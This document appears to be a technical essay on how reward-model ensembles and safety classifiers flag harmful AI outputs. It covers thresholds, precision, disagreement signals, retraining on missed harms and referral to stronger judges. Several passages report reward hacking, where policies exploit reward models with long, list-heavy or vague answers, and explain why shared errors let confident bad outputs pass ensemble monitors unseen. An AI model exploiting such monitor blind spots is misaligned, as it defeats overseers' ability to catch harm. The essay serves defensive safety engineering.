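To flag an output, an ensemble has to assess it without comparing it to another. Verified comparisons teach the ensemble which of two answers to a prompt is better, but the better answer may still be dangerous or the worse one acceptable. The clearest evidence that new labels improve flagging comes from single classifiers trained on labelled harms, not from reward model ensembles trained on more comparisons.

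### One threshold for many prompts

The simplest rule is to flag every output that scores below a fixed threshold. The rule can fail even if the ensemble ranks every pair correctly:

| Prompt | Score of a good answer | Score of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| How should I treat a small burn? | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Can I take these two medicines together? | −0.5 | −2.5 |

A threshold of zero misses the bad advice about burns and flags the good answer about medicines. Raising it to 1.5 catches both bad answers but still flags the good one, and no other threshold does better. The free constant in each prompt's scores can cause these errors.

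A benchmark can hide the problem if it rescales scores within each prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses programs to mark single answers as correct or incorrect. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and measures how well the rescaled scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. After rescaling, both bad answers in the table score 0 and both good ones score 1, so the reward model gets a perfect result.

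Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt can make reward scores comparable across prompts. Suppose a good and a bad answer score 3.0 and 1.0 on one prompt, and −0.5 and −2.5 on another. If the reference answers score 2.5 and −1.0, the differences are 0.5 for both good answers and −1.5 for both bad ones, so a threshold of −0.5 works for both prompts. Subtraction also removes any constant that an ensemble member adds to all its scores for a prompt, so the spread of the differences across members is a usable measure of disagreement. This method suits a customer service system with 500 common questions better than open-ended chat, where nobody has written reference answers. A stock refusal is a poor substitute for a reference answer, because annotators may prefer almost any answer, even a wrong one, to an unnecessary refusal.

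Another remedy is to train on labels for single outputs, such as "acceptable" or "harmful". *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a classifier doesn't need pairs, and that even Bradley-Terry training allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons help put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. They may also be easier to label, because the differences in quality are larger on average than between answers to the same prompt. If quality varies as much between prompts as within them, the typical difference is √2 times as large. But annotators may struggle to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a decent poem and a decent answer about tax.

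*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration layer that turns scores into probabilities before anyone uses them for safety decisions. Agnihotri and Kapoor's two-number adjustment, fitted with 100 labels, is one such layer, but it shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't correct constants that differ between prompts.

A team can also train a separate classifier to detect only harm. A general reward model may give a high score to a thorough answer to a dangerous request because people usually like thorough answers. The team can set the classifier's threshold without affecting how the reward model ranks helpful answers.

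### How many flags are right

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are bad. If a share $b$ of all outputs are bad, $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bR}{bR+(1-b)F}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad.

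| Recall | False positive rate | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 80% | 2% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

In the first row, reviewers read 575 flagged outputs to find 80 bad ones, a precision of 14%. Cutting the false positive rate to 2% doubles the precision, while catching every bad output raises it only to 17%. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are bad, precision in the first row falls to 1.6%.

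Measuring recall takes a lot of reviewing because the missed outputs are hard to find. In the first row, 20 bad outputs remain among 9,425 unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 500 of these at random will find about one on average, and none about a third of the time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), on a safety filter for AI agents, describes a check that takes less work. A stronger model judges the same cases without seeing the filter's decisions, then independent adjudicators examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The sample is necessary because both models may have missed the same harms.

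Retraining can also make an old threshold unsuitable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a fixed threshold as damaged if an update to the underlying model raises or lowers the false positive rate by a factor of two or more. In the example, going from 5% to 10% with the same recall would cut precision from 14% to 7%. Verifying labels could have a similar effect, since cleaner labels tend to widen score differences. In each retraining round, the team can score 5,000 outputs known to be good and set the threshold so that 100 of them fall below it. This keeps the false positive rate at about 2%, so recall can be compared across rounds.

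### Low scores and disagreement

A low mean score or high disagreement among the models in an ensemble may indicate a poor output. The scores below are differences from a reference answer.

| Four members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | Accept, but check a random sample |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.29 | Send to a person or stronger model before release |
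| −1.9, −2.1, −1.8, −2.2 | −2.0 | 0.18 | Reject or write a new answer |
| −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 | −2.0 | 1.29 | Hold back, review, and consider labelling for training |

The dangerous case is a bad output with scores like those in the first row, because neither signal flags it and it reaches the user.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically why disagreement can't expose such cases. Disagreement is measured by subtracting the ensemble's mean from each member's score, which removes any error that all members share. For example, if four members have a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average squared distance from the mean is 0.03, but the mean itself has a squared error of 1.01. If the two standard deviations are swapped, disagreement rises 25-fold to 0.75, while the squared error falls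 to 0.29. Only outside evidence, such as a human check, can show which ensemble is more accurate.

Using very different models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen grade about 1,000 short answers, and applied one threshold to their average score. The average made 156 mistakes, compared with 154, 159 and 169 for the individual models. All three models were wrong on 89 answers, 57% of the average's mistakes. These were general language models acting as graders, and the experiment didn't vary any training labels.

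Disagreement between ensemble members may still help detect unfamiliar outputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores to detect outputs unlike the training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring heads on the same labels and compared their scores on RewardBench, including its safety questions. It concludes that the heads disagree because of real differences in what they learned, but those differences don't necessarily help identify bad outputs.

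In simulations for *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study motivated by deepfake detection, reviewing the cases where ensemble members disagreed most caught fewer errors than reviewing those where the average prediction had the highest entropy. The paper also shows theoretically that adding members can make disagreement easier to measure while reducing the information it adds to the average prediction. The simulation result fits Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with error.

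A single reward model can also help flag poor outputs. Pan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a prompt asking for a "brief and practical tip". A useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. Their model predicts a range of ratings for each output. With 999 held-out outputs and a target of 90%, they would widen the ranges until at least 900 of the outputs' ratings fell within them. A team could then flag any output whose range extends below the lowest acceptable rating.

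The basic guarantee, however, holds only on average across outputs. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the ranges could miss the true rating of every harmful output and still cover 90% overall. The guarantee also assumes that new outputs resemble the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual outputs, but it requires the predicted ranges to become accurate as the amount of data grows.

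### Searching for high scores

Confident mistakes become more common when a system chooses the highest-scoring of many drafts, because this favours bad outputs that the ensemble overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with ensembles of five reward models. Its experiments come unusually close to varying label quantity, label quality and ensembling together, but they measure the quality of the chosen outputs, not how well the ensemble flags bad ones.

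A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels in place of human annotators and also scored the final outputs. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped at random. All ensemble members were trained on the same labels. The researchers compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a variance weight of 0.5, these give 1.0, 0.8 and 0.99 for the first output in the table of signals, and 1.0, −0.5 and about 0.4 for the second. The two conservative methods therefore rank the first output higher, while the mean ranks the two outputs equally.

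Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, used to select from up to 12,500 drafts, raised the final quality score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with an average single model. With noisy labels, the outputs selected by the mean rule eventually got worse as the number of drafts grew, but those selected by the two cautious rules did not.

A percentage gain in score depends on where the scale's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. Outputs chosen with the variance penalty beat those chosen by single models 57% of the time with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones, so label noise barely increased the ensemble's advantage. The plain mean also won 58% of the time with noisy labels, so most of the benefit at this model size came from averaging rather than from penalizing disagreement. The penalty mattered more when training a language model by reinforcement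 learning, where it raised the win rate from 51% to 59% with the smallest reward models and from 56% to 63% with the largest.

Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. With 25% of labels flipped, ensembling still improved results beyond the gain from adding data. Ensembles also helped when 35% of labels were flipped, which they tested at one dataset size. These experiments flipped labels at random, so they don't test the effect of habits that annotators share.

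The noisy labels also raised disagreement among ensemble members, even though every member trained on the same labels. Disagreement started much higher than with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times as the language model learned to maximise the mean score. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. This suggests that verifying labels could lower disagreement, even though it widens score differences. A team that reviews every output above a fixed level of disagreement may therefore need to lower that level after cleaning its labels.

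Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference labels, although their ensembles did improve the chosen outputs. In one comparison on Reddit summaries, the chosen outputs beat the original language model's outputs 90% of the time when ensemble members were pretrained separately, 87% when they shared a pretrained model, and 85% with a single reward model. Disagreement between members also rose as the language model learned to score well, as a warning signal should on unfamiliar outputs.

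But the researchers identified five flaws that every member rewarded. For example, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but roughly half of the model's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. All of these outputs could receive high scores with little sign of uncertainty. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

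One of the three tasks used labels for single outputs, which recorded whether one text followed from another. Reward models trained on these labels had no free constant in their scores, but every ensemble member still rewarded vagueness. The language model so learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

### Skywork's harmlessness scores

Skywork trained one of its single reward models on about 80,000 pairs and a newer one on 26 million. Both are based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on a harmlessness test was 56.8% for the older model and 82.8% for the newer one.

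The test comes from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,021 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A reward model gets an item right only if it scores the best answer above all the worse ones, of which there are at least two. If there are exactly two and the comparisons are independent, 56.8% on this test corresponds to about 75% pairwise accuracy and 82.8% to about 91%, so the 26-point gain is equivalent to about 16 points of pairwise accuracy. The test only compares answers to the same prompt, so a model could score 100% even if no single threshold separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

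Besides the number of labels, the sources of the data changed, and the newer data went through the eight rounds of curation and the automatic filters. The batch size also changed, but Liu and colleagues saw no effect on final performance. The starting model matters too, since another new 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, scored 75.8%. But a new model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 69.1%, well above the old model, which is good evidence that the data contributed a lot.

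Part of the improvement may come from learning a language model's preferences. GPT-4 supplied the benchmark's labels, and Zhou and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of a sample of harmlessness pairs. If the newer Skywork model matches GPT-4 on about 91% of pairs, it agrees with GPT-4 more often than people do. Most of the Skywork model's training labels also came from language models or automatic filters.

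On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the gain is smaller in percentage points, from 93.3% for an older version to 96.7%, but it halves the errors. *WorldPM* found a similar benefit from scale on polished but wrong answers, also with single models.

### Retraining on missed harms

A more direct test is to find harms that a classifier misses, add labelled examples and retrain it. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* with a 1.7-billion-parameter safety classifier used by customers of the security company Sangfor. This single model classifies requests and answers and is not a preference model.

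When the classifier misses a new kind of harm, Sangfor's security team confirms the problem and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half harmful and half benign. The benign examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones, so the classifier has to learn, for example, to distinguish help with illegal betting from advice on how to stop gambling, instead of flagging every mention of gambling. Another system checks the examples, and the researchers retrain the classifier from its original weights on all the data collected so far.

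The table shows results on gambling requests. "Hard" examples are those the original classifier got wrong or was unsure about.

| New training examples | Number | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| All generated examples | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples and some easy ones | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

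Training only on the hard cases left the false positive rate at 8.8%, so the easy examples mattered. The retrained classifiers had also been through three earlier rounds of training on other threats, but those rounds can't account for most of the improvement. On gambling, the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) started at 52% and was 58%, 55% and 60% after those rounds. It rose to 99% only when the researchers added gambling examples.

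These results strongly support targeted labels, but they don't measure the value of human verification, because language models wrote and checked nearly all the examples. Even the final classifier would produce many false alarms in ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 involves gambling and the measured rates hold, about 6% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.2% for the original classifier.

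Random labelling would find few examples of rare harms. If one output in 1,000 gives dangerous medical advice, doubling a random sample from 20,000 outputs to 40,000 adds only about 20 examples, for a total of about 40. To find 1,000 examples, a team would have to label about a million random outputs, or only 10,000 if it can find a group in which one in ten is harmful. The test set needs targeted examples as well. A recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points when measured on 40 harmful outputs, compared with 4 points on 400. The team should measure the false positive rate on ordinary outputs and use the real share of harmful outputs to calculate precision.

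To look for new harms, Ming and colleagues measure how far each conversation's meaning is from its ten nearest training examples, group the most distant ones, and send groups of at least 30 to the security team. This addresses a weakness of ensembles, whose members may agree on outputs far from their training data. An older method for detecting unusual inputs missed two new kinds of misinformation because the text looked ordinary.

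Retraining helps less on outputs that a classifier already judges reliably. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) took single classifiers that detect injuries in generated stories and retrained them on examples chosen to fool them. On ordinary stories, the estimated rate of injuries among accepted outputs fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000, but the change was not significant. The test contained too few missed injuries to measure a modest improvement.

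New labels can cause new mistakes. In its robotics experiments, *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether a robot had completed its task, and retrained the classifier as the robot's behaviour changed. On average, the classifier accepted 5% of failures in the first generation and 32% in the worst generation. After three rounds of new data that contained no failures, the retrained classifier accepted failures that the original had rejected. Retraining didn't cause every mistake, though. In another generation, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, and the original had also accepted two of those examined. A team should therefore keep old failures in the training set and in the tests, even if the latest batch contains none.

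### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A team can refer doubtful outputs to a person or a more capable model instead of rejecting them all. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on pairs of answers in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained a single reward model on 6,766 preference pairs and estimated its uncertainty from how far each new pair lay from the training data. The model reads both answers together and directly estimates the difference in quality, which avoids the free constant in separate reward scores. The most uncertain pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before answering.

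The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The experiment varied which pairs went to the judge, not the number or quality of training labels.

| Share of pairs referred | Overall, uncertain pairs | Overall, random pairs | Safety, uncertain pairs | Safety, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
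| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Referring 9.2% of pairs to the judge gained 1.9 points overall, or 38% of the possible improvement. Referral helped much less with safety. At the largest budget, choosing pairs at random gave better safety results than choosing the most uncertain ones. Some of that difference may be due to chance, but the reward model seems to have assigned low uncertainty to many of the safety mistakes the judge could correct.

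The benefit of referral also depends on how a team measures uncertainty. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested referral when a language model was choosing among several answers. Referring the cases with the smallest gaps between scores captured only 5% of the possible gain. Asking the model for a range around each score and referring the cases with the widest ranges captured 26%. A small gap may mean only that two answers are about equally good, in which case a better judge has little to correct.

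For single outputs, a second judge helps remove false alarms. In the earlier example, the ensemble flagged 80 bad outputs and 495 good ones. If a stronger judge confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the good ones, about 122 flags remain and precision rises from 14% to 59%. Recall falls from 80% to 72% because the judge dismisses 8 bad outputs. It cannot recover the 20 that the ensemble missed, because it is not given them to check.

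The team can find some of those 20 by also referring a random sample of accepted outputs and the accepted outputs furthest from the training data. The random sample will include only about one of them in every 470 outputs. But the team can't detect these confident mistakes from the scores or disagreement, so each one is worth verifying and using to search for similar outputs to label.
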